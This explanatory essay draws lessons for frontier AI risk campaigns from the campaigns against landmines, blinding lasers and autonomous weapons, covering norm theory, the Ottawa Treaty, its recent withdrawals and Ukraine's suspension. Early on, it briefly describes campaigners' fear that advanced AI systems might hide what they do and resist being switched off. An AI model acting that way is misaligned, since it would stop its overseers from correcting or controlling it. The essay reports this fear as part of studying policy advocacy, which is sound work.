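# What campaigns on landmines, cluster munitions, killer robots and biotechnology teach about campaigning on frontier AI risk

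## How advocacy campaigns work and what AI campaigners want

Since 2023 a small movement of researchers, volunteers and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) has pressed governments and companies to pause, ban or regulate the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because its members think the technology might cause a catastrophe. They often cite earlier campaigns as proof that this can be done, above all the one that led to the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines. Other campaigns won bans on blinding lasers and cluster munitions, or kept genetically modified crops out of most European fields. The campaign against autonomous weapons has so far won no treaty. It is unclear whether any of these campaigns' methods would work on AI. Landmines were cheap, old and of doubtful military value by the time most governments gave them up, and surgeons had treated their victims for decades.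 The most advanced AI earns a lot of money, governments prize it for strategic reasons, and people fear it mainly for harm that has not yet happened.

### What campaigners fear and what they ask for

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a few companies build at great cost. Because the same model can draft contracts, write software and answer questions about biology, restricting it affects uses people want as well as those they fear. Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction. Campaigners mostly worry about two ways this could happen. Someone might use a model to cause a catastrophe, for example by designing a pathogen. Or developers might build systems that outperform people at most work, including AI research, without knowing how to make those systems pursue the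 intended goals. Such systems might then hide what they were doing and resist attempts to switch them off. No such catastrophe has happened yet, but AI already causes lesser harms, such as fraud, and campaigners treat some incidents as warnings.

AI campaigners make three kinds of demand. A pause, or moratorium, is a temporary halt to training models beyond some level of capability. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American NGO, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months. A ban has no end date and is usually aimed at superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. Binding safety rules would let companies keep building models, but would penalise them for breaking requirements such as testing for dangerous abilities, admitting outside inspectors or reporting accidents. A single country can pass safety rules,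 and a company that obeys them can keep its product. A company or country that accepts a pause or a ban falls behind its rivals unless they accept it too, so advocates of these measures soon turn to treaties.

### The model of a campaign

Political scientists have studied such campaigns since the 1990s, and two works from 1998 supply most of the vocabulary. In *Activists beyond Borders*, Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described transnational advocacy networks, groups of organisations in several countries that share a cause and constantly exchange information. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) asked how the cause of a few people becomes a standard for nearly every government. They called such a standard a norm, meaning a shared idea of appropriate behaviour for actors of a certain kind. A norm can exist even when some actors violate it.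 When the United States explained why it felt compelled to keep using landmines in South Korea, Finnemore and Sikkink took the explanation as evidence of a norm against mines, because a government that recognised no such norm would not have needed to explain itself.

Somebody first has to raise an issue, and the amount of suffering does not determine which issues get raised. Sikkink recalls in her chapter of Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito's volume on transnational advocacy that husbands beat their wives long before the 1990s, but violence against women became a global issue only after activists documented several practices that people had regarded as separate and grouped them together.

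Campaigners then frame the problem, choosing which features to present so that an audience sees it as a certain kind of wrong. Opponents of female genital mutilation made little headway while they called the practice female circumcision, because most people had no objection to male circumcision. The new name led people to see the practice as an injury rather than a custom. Grafting goes further by tying a new demand to a rule or taboo that people already accept. States had prohibited poison long before anyone fired a gas shell, and the political scientist Richard Price found that the association with poison helped to sustain the prohibition on chemical weapons. Such links are seldom obvious until someone argues for them. AI campaigners link AI to nuclear weapons and pandemics.

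Keck and Sikkink thought that campaigns did best when they concerned legal equality, or bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people with a short causal chain between the act and the injury. Finnemore and Sikkink use this to explain why the campaign for women's suffrage spread around the world while the temperance campaign, which many of the same people organised, never did. Price is more sceptical that the nature of the harm matters so much. He argued that chemical weapons are no more terrible than others that armies kept. If he is right, history and skill count for more, which would be good news for AI campaigners, because although an AI catastrophe would injure innocent people, the causal chain from a training run to a death is long and experts dispute most of its links.

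A small group can frame its issue well and still go unheard. Much depends on gatekeepers, established organisations whose adoption of an issue leads others to take it up. The political scientist Charli Carpenter gives the example of the campaign against "killer robots", weapons that would choose and attack targets without human control, in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*. A committee of specialists had warned about these weapons since 2004, but the large NGOs had ignored its calls for a ban. In 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report demanding one. Within a month nine well-known organisations had joined a steering committee, and 30 NGOs came to a London conference before the campaign launched in April 2013.

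Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), in *Targeting Lethal Weapons*, think that this kind of account credits the big organisations with too much control. They examined six disarmament campaigns through interviews, career histories and the links between websites. They found the same small group of professionals moving between NGOs and leading successive campaigns, bringing their contacts and legal arguments with them. On this view, a campaign starts when these people have time and money to spare, or when an organisation wants to be first to own a subject. The campaign against killer robots is hard for almost any theory to explain, because there were no victims, no simple message and no government willing to act as sponsor, and two other global weapons campaigns were already competing for staff. That competition makes spare capacity an unlikely explanation, and rivalry between organisations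 fits better. Carpenter's sequence of eight years of neglect followed by a rush still holds, but Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen offer a reason for the timing of the rush that has little to do with public readiness. For AI campaigners, the practical question is whether to seek support from the heads of a few famous organisations or from the experienced campaigners who move among them.

Keck and Sikkink observed that the most common tactic was "information politics", gathering credible facts and getting them to people who can act on them. Naming and shaming is the hostile form of this tactic. After the first Geneva Convention of 1864, the Red Cross taught soldiers the new rules of war and also collected reports of violations, which it publicised to embarrass the violators. Naming and shaming exploits the gap between what a government has promised and what it does, so it works only if the government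 has made a promise and minds being embarrassed.

NGOs cannot vote on treaties, so they also need governments on their side. Keck and Sikkink popularized the term "boomerang" for campaigns in which activists who cannot move their own government find allies abroad and get a foreign government to pressure it. Brazilian campaigners for an ecological reserve in the Amazon, for example, enlisted the United States to put pressure on Brazil. Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito caution that the boomerang has always described a fairly small share of campaigns, typically those with a powerful democratic ally and a weaker, authoritarian target. It fits poorly when the target is the United States, as in campaigns to abolish the death penalty. Frontier AI presents the same difficulty, because the leading developers are mostly American and Chinese, and no potential ally is more powerful than either country. In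 the weapons campaigns, the governments that helped were middle powers, Canada on landmines and Norway on cluster munitions, and they contributed diplomats and legitimacy more than coercive power.

Campaigners and their allies must then choose a forum, whose procedures determine who may speak and who can block a decision. Under a consensus rule any single state can do so, and blocked campaigners may attempt a venue shift, which means moving the talks to a forum with different rules. The landmine campaign and its allied governments did this on the way to the Ottawa Treaty. *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy* (Hall, Reiners and colleagues, 2025) describes a quieter shift. Human rights advocates turned from United Nations bodies made up of diplomats to committees of independent experts, whom some advocates had known before the experts' election, and worked with them on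 how to interpret the treaties. Professional habits also matter. According to Finnemore and Sikkink, many World Bank economists resisted projects for basic human needs because they could not quantify the costs and benefits.

Campaigners most often quote the part of the model that describes how a norm spreads. Finnemore and Sikkink divide this process into emergence, cascade and internalisation. During emergence, committed people whom they call norm entrepreneurs persuade governments more or less one at a time. Past a tipping point, governments adopt the norm largely because others have, and at the end hardly anyone debates it. Women's suffrage is their best-documented case. After the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, it took until 1930 for twenty states to give women the vote, and each did so under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. Some 48 more followed in the next twenty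 years, even where there was no domestic pressure. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that governments follow one another because they want to belong and to be seen as legitimate at home and abroad, and because their leaders want to think well of themselves.

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms rarely reach a tipping point before a third of states accept them. About a third, 60 governments, backed a landmine ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty seven months later. But Finnemore and Sikkink call the hypothesis tentative and admit that nobody has a theory of why tipping happens or a way to predict it. The fraction comes from norms that did spread, so it is a poor target for campaigners. It also treats governments as interchangeable, although Finnemore and Sikkink say that some states are critical, meaning that the goal fails without them. France and Britain, both producers of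 mines, came to support the ban in mid-1997, while the United States stayed out and the norm spread regardless. Frontier AI is more concentrated than mines ever were, so 60 governments with no frontier developer among them could renounce the technology without any company having to cancel a training run.

The model is nearly thirty years old, and its founding cases were mostly liberal causes. Hall and colleagues point out that scholars long neglected campaigners on the other side, who now use the same methods. CitizenGo, a right-wing petition organisation, has 18 million members. About 130 countries restrict NGOs' access to foreign money. Anyone can now start a campaign by putting a petition online, but NGOs that turn professional to secure their funding tend to moderate their demands. An AI group that begins by asking for a ban may do the same as it grows.

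### Three measures of success

People who say that a campaign "worked" may mean that governments adopted a rule, that the people it targeted changed their behaviour, or that the harm fell. Researchers who study environmental agreements draw much the same distinction. *Multiple Measurement of International Regime Effectiveness*, which compares the ozone and climate regimes, uses the terms output, outcome and impact. Keck and Sikkink's scale has five stages: getting an issue on the agenda, then changing what governments say, their procedures, their policies and finally what they do. The first three stages come before any rule exists and none covers harm, so a campaign can get through most of the scale while the problem stays as bad as before.

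A rule may not change behaviour because the government never meant to follow it. The political scientist Beth Simmons, whose findings Sikkink summarises, showed that fully authoritarian governments often ratify human rights treaties for show, whereas many of the same treaties improve conduct in countries moving towards democracy. Slow implementation and weak administration also keep rules from changing behaviour. Ecuador set up an agency to coordinate policy on children after it ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, while Argentina, according to the volume by Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito, took fifteen years to move beyond formal ratification. Behaviour can also change before the rules do, as when governments gave women the vote before any international agreement called for it.

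A widely adopted treaty may do little to reduce total consumption of the product it regulates, as tobacco shows. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention dates from 2003 and binds 181 countries. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control on global cigarette consumption* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) looked for a break in the trend after 2003 in 71 countries that smoke over 95% of the world's cigarettes. It first tested whether the yearly change in consumption had shifted. It then forecast what each country would have smoked, given its economy, politics and tobacco industry, if the relationships from before 2003 had continued to hold. Neither method showed that the global decline, which began around 1985, had sped up. But annual consumption per adult was more than 1,000 cigarettes below the forecast in high-income countries and more than 500 above it in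 low- and middle-income ones.

The treaty influenced every country to some degree, so Hoffman and colleagues had no unaffected group for comparison. They accept that its individual policies, such as tobacco taxes and smoke-free laws, work where governments fully carry them out. They also note that strict rules in one place can push companies towards places with fewer rules. A rule on frontier AI that only some countries adopted could have the same effect.

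Harm is the most important measure and the hardest to interpret. Sikkink describes an "information paradox" in which activists who expose abuses make the world look worse, because people now know about abuses they used to miss. Brazil scores worse on the two standard indices of state repression under democracy than in the last years of its military government, though almost no expert on the country believes repression was worse. Researchers score the indices from annual reports, and the early reports were short, relied on few sources and, in the American government's case, were lenient toward anti-communist allies. On one index, the score for state killings improves only when they fall below fifty, so a fall from 200 to 80 does not change it.

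Counts of AI incidents are open to the same distortion, since a campaign that obliges companies to report accidents will increase the number reported. The catastrophe itself has not happened, so there is nothing to count. If advanced AI never kills millions of people, that fact alone won't show whether a pause prevented it or the danger was never real. Anyone judging these campaigns has to rely on the rules governments adopt, how companies behave, and indirect signs of danger such as tests of what the models can do.

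## How landmines were banned without the great powers

An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive charge that a person sets off by stepping on it or pulling a tripwire. Armies laid them by the million in the Second World War, mostly to slow infantry and to stop enemy engineers from removing the larger anti-tank mines, and for decades hardly anyone outside the military objected. International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, treated mines much like rifles, as legitimate weapons that soldiers might misuse. Governments added some limits in 1980, in a protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a Geneva treaty forum that decides by consensus. The protocol banned aiming mines at civilians and required armies to record pre-planned minefields. It did not cover civil wars, where soldiers and rebels were laying a large share of the mines.

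Seventeen years later, 122 governments signed a treaty that bans the weapon outright. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. AI campaigners like this precedent because a coalition of mostly small and medium-sized countries got a strict rule without waiting for the strongest ones. The treaty's record is also long enough to judge, and it includes the departure of five members since the end of 2025.

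### From the hospitals to a deadline

Surgeons and relief workers in Afghanistan, Cambodia, Angola and Mozambique were the first to notice the harm landmines were doing. In 1991 Robin Coupland and a colleague described 757 mine patients in the *British Medical Journal*. Coupland was a surgeon with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Swiss-based organisation that watches over the laws of war. People who had stepped on a buried mine typically lost a foot or a leg. The blast drove soil and scraps of shoe into the rest of the limb, so surgeons had to operate repeatedly. Doctors could now describe a distinct injury caused by a particular weapon. The same year two American human rights groups, Asia Watch and Physicians for Human Rights, published *The Coward's War*, a report on Cambodia. They estimated that one Cambodian in 236 had lost a limb, and they called for a ban on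 mines.

In October 1992 six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL): Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group (MAG), Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, which paid the coordinator, Jody Williams. MAG's staff cleared mines, the veterans ran a clinic for amputees in Cambodia and could talk to soldiers as former soldiers, and Human Rights Watch had lawyers. All the members called for an end to the use, production, stockpiling and trade of anti-personnel mines. Beyond that, each national group campaigned as it saw fit, and by 1997 the ICBL had more than a thousand member organisations.

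The campaign made its first gains with national governments. Senator Patrick Leahy got the United States to suspend exports of the mines in 1992, and other exporters followed. France, which Handicap International had lobbied hard, asked the UN in 1993 to reopen the CCW's mine protocol. Governments met to revise it in Vienna in autumn 1995 and in Geneva the following spring. Campaigners built a simulated minefield for delegates to walk through and published lists of the governments that supported a ban, but any one government could block a proposal. The May 1996 protocol extended the rules to civil wars, required mines to contain enough metal for a detector to find, and required mines outside fenced and guarded fields to destroy themselves. Governments could postpone parts of this for nine years. The campaigners thought the protocol was worse than weak, because it gave legal approval to a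 new generation of self-destructing mines that the richer armies wanted to keep.

But the meetings had shown that about forty governments wanted more. Canada invited them to a strategy conference in October 1996. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 50 states took part and 24 more sent observers. In his closing speech, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked them all to return to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty, though no agreed text existed. His officials had warned the ICBL and the ICRC but hardly any of the governments attending, and several allied diplomats were furious. The deadline took away the opponents' best tactic, which was to prolong the talks.

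### How campaigners redefined an ordinary weapon

In his 1998 article *Reversing the Gun Sights*, Richard Price examined how private groups had changed governments' minds about landmines, even though governments listen least to outsiders on military matters. He did not think the scale of the injuries was enough to explain the change, because mines had maimed civilians in earlier wars and nobody had organised against them. In Price's account, the campaigners made landmines an issue by supplying information, recruited allies through their networks, tied the new demand to older prohibitions, and made governments explain in public why they still needed the weapon.

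Campaigners changed whose experience counted through the information they supplied. Military engineers had discussed mines in terms of density, delay and cost per kilometre of front. Campaigners talked about farmers, herders and children collecting firewood, and they brought survivors to the conferences. Tun Channareth, a Cambodian who had lost both legs, spoke to delegates in several countries and later accepted the Nobel Peace Prize on the ICBL's behalf.

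The most important existing norm that campaigners built on was the distinction between civilians and combatants, on which the laws of war rest. A soldier with a rifle chooses a target, but a mine is set off by its victim, whether soldier or child, and it can still go off after the war ends. Governments that defended mines answered that a careful army could fence and map its minefields and clear them afterwards, so the fault lay with careless users. Campaigners replied that almost no army did this in a real war, and that a rule armies could obey only under ideal conditions protected no one. If they were right, regulating use made no sense and the weapon itself had to be banned. This was the central disagreement of the CCW talks, and the campaigners won it mostly with field evidence of how armies had behaved.

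Campaigners could also point to chemical weapons as a precedent for a total ban. Governments had renounced these weapons even though they worked, and in January 1993 they opened for signature a treaty that also banned making and storing them. Speakers at the launch of a later ICBL report traced the landmine treaty's phrase "under any circumstances" to the chemical weapons treaty (UNOG Newsroom, *UNIDIR Press conference*, 2025).

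Campaigners also attacked the claim that armies needed mines. The ICRC commissioned a retired British brigadier, Patrick Blagden, to study their use in 26 conflicts since 1940. In *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, published in March 1996, he found no case in which the mines had played a major part in deciding a war, and concluded that their limited value did not come close to justifying the damage. Dozens of serving and retired officers endorsed the study. In April, fifteen retired American generals and admirals, including Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition commander in the 1991 Gulf War, told President Clinton in a full-page newspaper letter that a ban would be militarily responsible.

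A study paid for by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) found that landmines had not decided the outcome of wars. This helped the campaign a great deal, because a defence minister could now support a ban without seeming naive. But the finding was weaker evidence for a ban than it looked. Very few weapons decide wars by themselves, and mines might still save the lives of the soldiers behind them. The ICRC already wanted a ban, and America's serving chiefs of staff told Congress in 1997 that they still needed mines.

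The sceptical reading is that governments gave up a weapon they did not want. Petrova (2018), in *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, disputes the general claim that only useless weapons get banned. In her account, NGOs compared the armed forces' own justifications with the results and with the laws of war those forces said they followed, which moved the decision from commanders into public debate. That fits the American case, in which the military fought to keep landmines and the government had to defend keeping them. It fits less well for the many signatories that had no enemy likely to invade and had not laid a mine in decades. They gave up little by signing in 1997, though nobody knew then whether the ban would become a greater sacrifice later.

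AI campaigners can copy some of this. Researchers who leave AI companies and warn against what the companies are building are a counterpart to the retired generals, but there is no counterpart to the surgeons.

### The campaign's numbers

Many of the campaign's best-known figures were wrong. Campaigners, UN officials and journalists repeated that 100 million or more mines lay in the ground, that a mine killed or maimed someone every twenty minutes, or about 26,000 people a year, and that clearing them all would take 1,100 years. The Norwegian Nobel Committee cited the figure of more than 100 million when it gave the 1997 Peace Prize to the ICBL and Williams. These totals came largely from the American State Department and the UN, which had added up national estimates not based on surveys. The State Department cut its own figure to between 60 and 70 million in 1998. In Mozambique, for example,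 the UN had estimated about two million mines, but the true total seems to have been around a tenth of that. When the country announced in 2015 that it had cleared its known minefields, the HALO Trust, a demining charity that had done about four-fifths of the work, had destroyed some 171,000 mines.

Other figures were selective. The casualty counts included victims of anti-vehicle mines and unexploded shells, which the treaty does not ban. The posters showed children, and this emphasis had a basis, since children are over a third of the civilian victims whose age the ICBL's researchers know. But MAG's *2025 Landmine Monitor out now* (2025) points out that the people most exposed are men and boys who farm, herd or collect scrap metal on land they suspect is dangerous.

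Laurie Boulden, an American arms control analyst, warned in the *Washington Post* in 1998 that inflated totals of buried mines made the problem look hopeless and could drive donors away. Deminers objected that a huge global count encouraged donors to pay for the number of mines lifted. They thought land returned to use was a better measure, since one mine, or the rumour of one, is enough to keep a family off a field. The inflated totals did some damage to clearance in the 1990s but seem to have done very little to the ban. No government left the treaty over the numbers, and the corrections did not greatly embarrass the campaign. Its main claim, that mines went on maiming civilians for years after the fighting stopped, was true whether there were ten million mines in the ground or a hundred million. Campaigners who quote a probability of human extinction have less room for error, since the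 number is most of their claim and no survey can correct it later.

### Rules that nobody could veto

Axworthy's invitation started a negotiation outside any existing institution, so its organisers could write the rules. Austria drafted a text, which governments discussed in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels during the first half of 1997. To take full part in the final negotiation in Oslo that September, a government first had to sign a declaration supporting a comprehensive ban, and 97 did so in Brussels in June. Governments that did not sign could attend only as observers. In Oslo, delegates could settle disputed points by a two-thirds vote. The ICBL had a seat in the room and could speak, whereas it had been kept out of much of the CCW negotiation. Article 19 of the treaty forbids reservations, the declarations by which a government joins a treaty but exempts itself from part of it.

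The United States tested these rules almost at once. It had wanted to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing UN-linked body in Geneva that includes all the major military powers and works by consensus, but talks on mines never started there. American diplomats therefore came to Oslo in September asking for an exemption for South Korea, a definition that would let them keep the anti-personnel mines packed with their anti-tank systems, a nine-year delay and a right to withdraw in wartime. Any of these demands could have survived in a forum where Washington had a veto. The other delegations refused them, partly because the ICBL was publicly urging them to accept no exceptions and partly because the press was paying close attention. Diana, Princess of Wales, who had walked through an Angolan minefield that January, had died the day before the conference opened. The Americans gave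 up on 17 September, and the conference adopted the text the next day.

Negotiating without the great powers' consent produces a strict treaty because the governments that would weaken it are absent or outvoted, but the treaty then binds only the countries willing to join. In 1997 the alternative was a forum that included all the great powers but held no negotiations, so the choice was easier than it looks. The treaty was also useful without them, because each country that stopped laying mines protected its own farmers, whatever Russia did. Little of this holds for frontier AI, because a country that renounces it is not protected from a model trained elsewhere.

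The treaty's members promise never to use, make, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their land within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear. The treaty created no inspectorate, so the ICBL's researchers have compiled *Landmine Monitor*, an annual report on every country, including non-members, since 1999. Countries signed the treaty in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997, and it entered into force on 1 March 1999, faster than any earlier multilateral arms treaty.

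### What changed, and what did not

The treaty has done well at setting rules. It has 162 members, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined recently. The major military powers that were outside it in 1997 still are.

Members' behaviour changed a great deal. *Landmine Monitor 2026*, as quoted by Global Rift, reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all, and that 32 members have cleared every minefield they knew of, most recently Croatia in March 2026. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) gives totals of about 163 square kilometres cleared and 115,453 mines destroyed in 2025, with 95% of that land in member states. Three of them, Cambodia, Croatia and Iraq, did 81% of the work. The pace is slowing, though, and MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) still lists at least 65 states and other areas with known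 or suspected contamination.

Stigmatisation makes a weapon so disreputable that even states free to use it hesitate, so the behaviour of non-members is the better test of it. The legal trade in anti-personnel mines had practically stopped by the late 1990s. More than fifty countries once made them, but by the early 2020s only about a dozen still did or reserved the right to. The United States has hardly used them since the Gulf War in 1991. Petrova argues that the treaty restrained American policy, but the wars America fought in those years also gave it little reason to lay minefields, and the two explanations are hard to separate. The restraint gave way in November 2024, when a new need arose and the Biden administration agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, a treaty member. Landmine Monitor (2025) records the transfers.

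Others still use landmines. According to *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, the Monitor's researchers found new use by Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea, and by armed groups in twelve countries, including Colombia and Togo. Many of these groups make their own mines. The treaty bans homemade mines too, but it relies on governments to enforce it, and they can close a factory more easily than they can stop rebels from making mines with fertiliser and pressure plates.

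The treaty currently looks worst when judged by casualties. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than the year before and the most since 2020. About 84% were civilians. The recorded total has roughly doubled since 2013, when it had fallen to about 3,500. Just over half of the 2025 casualties were in two countries that have not joined the treaty. Myanmar had 1,891, as both sides in its civil war lay mines, and Syria had 1,602, as people return home across old minefields after the fall of the Assad government. Improvised mines cause many of the casualties, but MAG reported that casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines tripled between 2020 and 2024.

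The treaty probably did reduce the harm, because 55 million mines were destroyed, though most would have stayed in storage and nobody knows exactly how many. Its failures have mostly been failures to reach the warring parties. The annual casualty counts vary with who compiles them and include only recorded casualties, so they can't be compared with the campaign's old estimate of 26,000 a year.

### Five members leave

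In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty, and Finland announced the same intention two weeks later. All five countries border Russia. Their parliaments approved withdrawal by large margins, including 157 to 18 in Finland and 413 to 15 in Poland's lower house. Withdrawal takes effect six months after a country gives notice. The Baltic states left at the end of December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. They were the first countries to leave the treaty. Lithuania had already left the treaty on cluster munitions in March 2025.

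The governments that left the ban argued that their circumstances had changed. Russia had attacked a neighbour in 2022 and used mines on a huge scale, and no treaty had stopped it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine exits global mine ban for self-defense reasons* reports that these states had concluded that the ban narrowed their options against Russia. They have long borders and small armies, and Finland's frontier with Russia runs for over 1,300 kilometres. Minefields are a cheap way to slow an attacker and push him towards ground covered by artillery. The war in Ukraine seemed to confirm this in 2023, when dense Russian minefields helped to stop the Ukrainian counteroffensive. The ministers said they would keep to the rest of the laws of war, and Finland promised to use mines responsibly, with records and markings. The governments also hoped that preparing to use mines would deter Russia, so that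 they would never have to use them.

Campaigners accept that the withdrawals were legal but call them a retreat from the norm. Their main argument is that the victims will be the defenders' own people. In Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense* (2025), Mark Hiznay of Human Rights Watch, an editor of the 2025 Monitor, speaks of decades of clearance and of new victims. Almost a quarter of Ukraine may already be contaminated with mines and unexploded ordnance. Campaigners add that the treaty still allows anti-tank mines and mines that a soldier sets off by hand after seeing the target, so defenders would still have obstacles to use. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) urges other governments to condemn the withdrawals loudly. This is naming and shaming, but its targets are unusual because they are democracies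 that had been model members; Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million mines to comply.

The states that left the treaty do not deny that mines maim civilians, but they think occupation would be worse. The campaigners' most relevant claim, made in 1996, is that anti-personnel mines add little to a defence. The war in Ukraine has not settled whether this is true. The minefields that stopped the 2023 offensive combined anti-tank and anti-personnel mines and were covered by drones and artillery, so it is hard to say what the anti-personnel mines contributed beyond making the other mines slower and deadlier to clear. Whoever is right, both the treaty's critics and its admirers were wrong to think governments had given up a worthless weapon for good, because the value of mines to Finland, for example, depended on how likely it thought an invasion was.

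For a generation, the absence of the great powers did little harm to the treaty in Europe. It became a serious weakness when one of them looked ready to attack members. A pause in AI development that left out a leading developer would have this weakness from the start.

Two of the five countries that left, Poland and Finland, plan to manufacture millions of anti-personnel mines, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026). Customary international law, which can bind states outside a treaty if enough states treat its rule as law, is unlikely to stop them. Practice Source's legal analysis *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention* notes that countries such as India, Israel, Pakistan and South Korea never accepted the ban, which makes it difficult to claim that everyone must obey it. Governments have followed their neighbours out of the treaty much as they once followed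 others in, but so far only countries on the Russian border have left.

### Ukraine's "suspension"

Ukraine's move worries the treaty's lawyers more. Article 20 lets a member withdraw with six months' notice, but if the member is at war when the six months end, its withdrawal takes effect only when the war ends. The drafters wanted to stop governments from leaving when they were most tempted to lay mines. President Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal on 29 June 2025, but withdrawal would not have released Ukraine from any of its obligations while the war lasted. Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) describes how the government pushed a law through within days in July, without public consultation. That month, the government also told the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation instead.

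Ukraine relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties to suspend the mine ban convention. The article lets a state escape an obligation after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee, and Ukraine argues that it did not face a full-scale invasion when it joined. Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) explains the step as an attempt to restore reciprocity with Russia, which has used the mines throughout and is not bound by the ban, but finds it hard to reconcile with treaty law. Norwegian People's Aid's *Ukraine remains bound by its obligations under the Anti-personnel Mine Ban Convention* argues that the negotiators clearly foresaw war, since they wrote a clause about members at war. Human Rights Watch's *States should protect civilians defend international law from challenges to mine*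 (2025) adds that Article 62 does not apply during armed conflict and that weapons treaties are needed most in wartime.

The legal argument against Ukraine is strong, and the other members accepted it. According to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*, they rejected Ukraine's suspension at their December 2025 meeting and affirmed that the treaty's obligations hold during armed conflict. Members including Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia had also lodged formal objections. These governments are friendly to Ukraine, and several arm or finance its defence. None proposed to punish Ukraine, and the treaty gives them no penalty to impose. The Monitor's researchers reported in November 2026 that Ukraine had been using anti-personnel mines.

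## How blinding lasers were banned in advance

On 13 October 1995, delegates at the Vienna conference that failed to agree on new rules for landmines adopted a fourth protocol to the CCW, which forbids governments to use or transfer lasers designed to blind people permanently. Several armies had built prototypes, but none had fielded the weapon in significant numbers. The protocol is the best-known modern case of a preventive ban, a prohibition that governments accept before a technology is in wide use. According to the ICRC's *Ban on blinding laser weapons now in force* (1998), blinding lasers were the first weapon that governments had outlawed before its use in battle since exploding bullets in 1868.

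AI campaigners also want rules before the harm they fear occurs. The forum is relevant to them too, because the CCW decides by consensus, so the United States, which had spent heavily on these lasers, could have blocked the protocol alone. The US had opposed any such treaty until six weeks before delegates adopted this one.

Armies have used lasers to measure the distance to targets since the 1960s, and later began using them to guide bombs and missiles. The eye is unusually vulnerable to lasers because it focuses light on the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back. A beam too weak to harm skin can destroy the centre of the retina, and surgeons cannot repair it. According to the ICRC's *Blinding laser weapons*, a question-and-answer sheet from its campaign, a beam half a metre wide could sweep silently across a group of people a kilometre away. Goggles block only the wavelengths their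 makers anticipated, and a weapon can fire several at once.

### From science fiction to an arms fair

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, but for more than a decade hardly any government was interested. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters 1996) recounts that experts who met in Lucerne in 1974 and Lugano in 1976 discussed lasers as "future weapons", and that some doubted anyone would build them soon. A few governments tried again during the 1978–1980 negotiations that created the CCW. The idea lapsed for lack of support, according to a 1988 opinion by US Army lawyers that appears in the ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law*.

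In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked the International Conference of the Red Cross, where governments meet the Red Cross societies, to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. The few governments interested in the weapon objected. Most others thought such weapons were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* by Doswald-Beck (1996), an ICRC lawyer who took part in the later negotiations. The conference settled for a general appeal to take care when developing new weapons.

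ICRC staff then read military journals, found signs that armies were developing lasers to blind soldiers, and convened four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. The first considered whether anyone was likely to mass-produce the weapons. At the second, laser and eye specialists worked out what the beams would do to a person. Governments opposed to a rule had argued that blindness was no worse than other war wounds, so the third meeting compared them, using battlefield statistics and the experience of surgeons and psychiatrists. The ICRC invited 37 officials from 22 countries to the last meeting in a personal capacity, so they could go further than their governments had. They disagreed about whether blinding soldiers was already illegal, but a large majority favoured a new CCW protocol.

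Without the campaign against landmines, these findings might have had no effect. The Vienna conference was called to deal with mines, and Sweden had to press hard for wording in the request that allowed any other subject. Most governments worried that lasers would distract from mines. In February 1995 President Clinton still gave this as his reason for opposing talks on lasers, in letters to members of Congress who were leading opponents of mines. By then 25 countries had spoken in favour of a laser protocol at the preparatory meetings, and only the United States opposed having one at all.

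The ICRC sent delegates to ministries, asked national Red Cross societies to lobby their politicians, and published an eight-page brochure in September 1994. It never tried to organise street protests. Doctors, blind people and veterans supported the campaign through groups such as the World Medical Association, the World Blind Union and the Blinded Veterans Association. The European Parliament, the Organization of African Unity and the Inter-Parliamentary Union also backed a ban, but all three did so while discussing landmines. The laser campaign could manage without a mass movement partly because it benefited from the attention that the movement against landmines had attracted.

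In spring 1995 Norinco, a Chinese arms company, offered a "laser disturber" for sale at an arms fair in the Philippines, promising in a leaflet that it would injure or dizzy the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was preparing to buy a laser that fitted on an M16 rifle. Doswald-Beck thinks these setbacks helped the campaign, because officials who had thought such weapons were far off could now read a sales leaflet for one.

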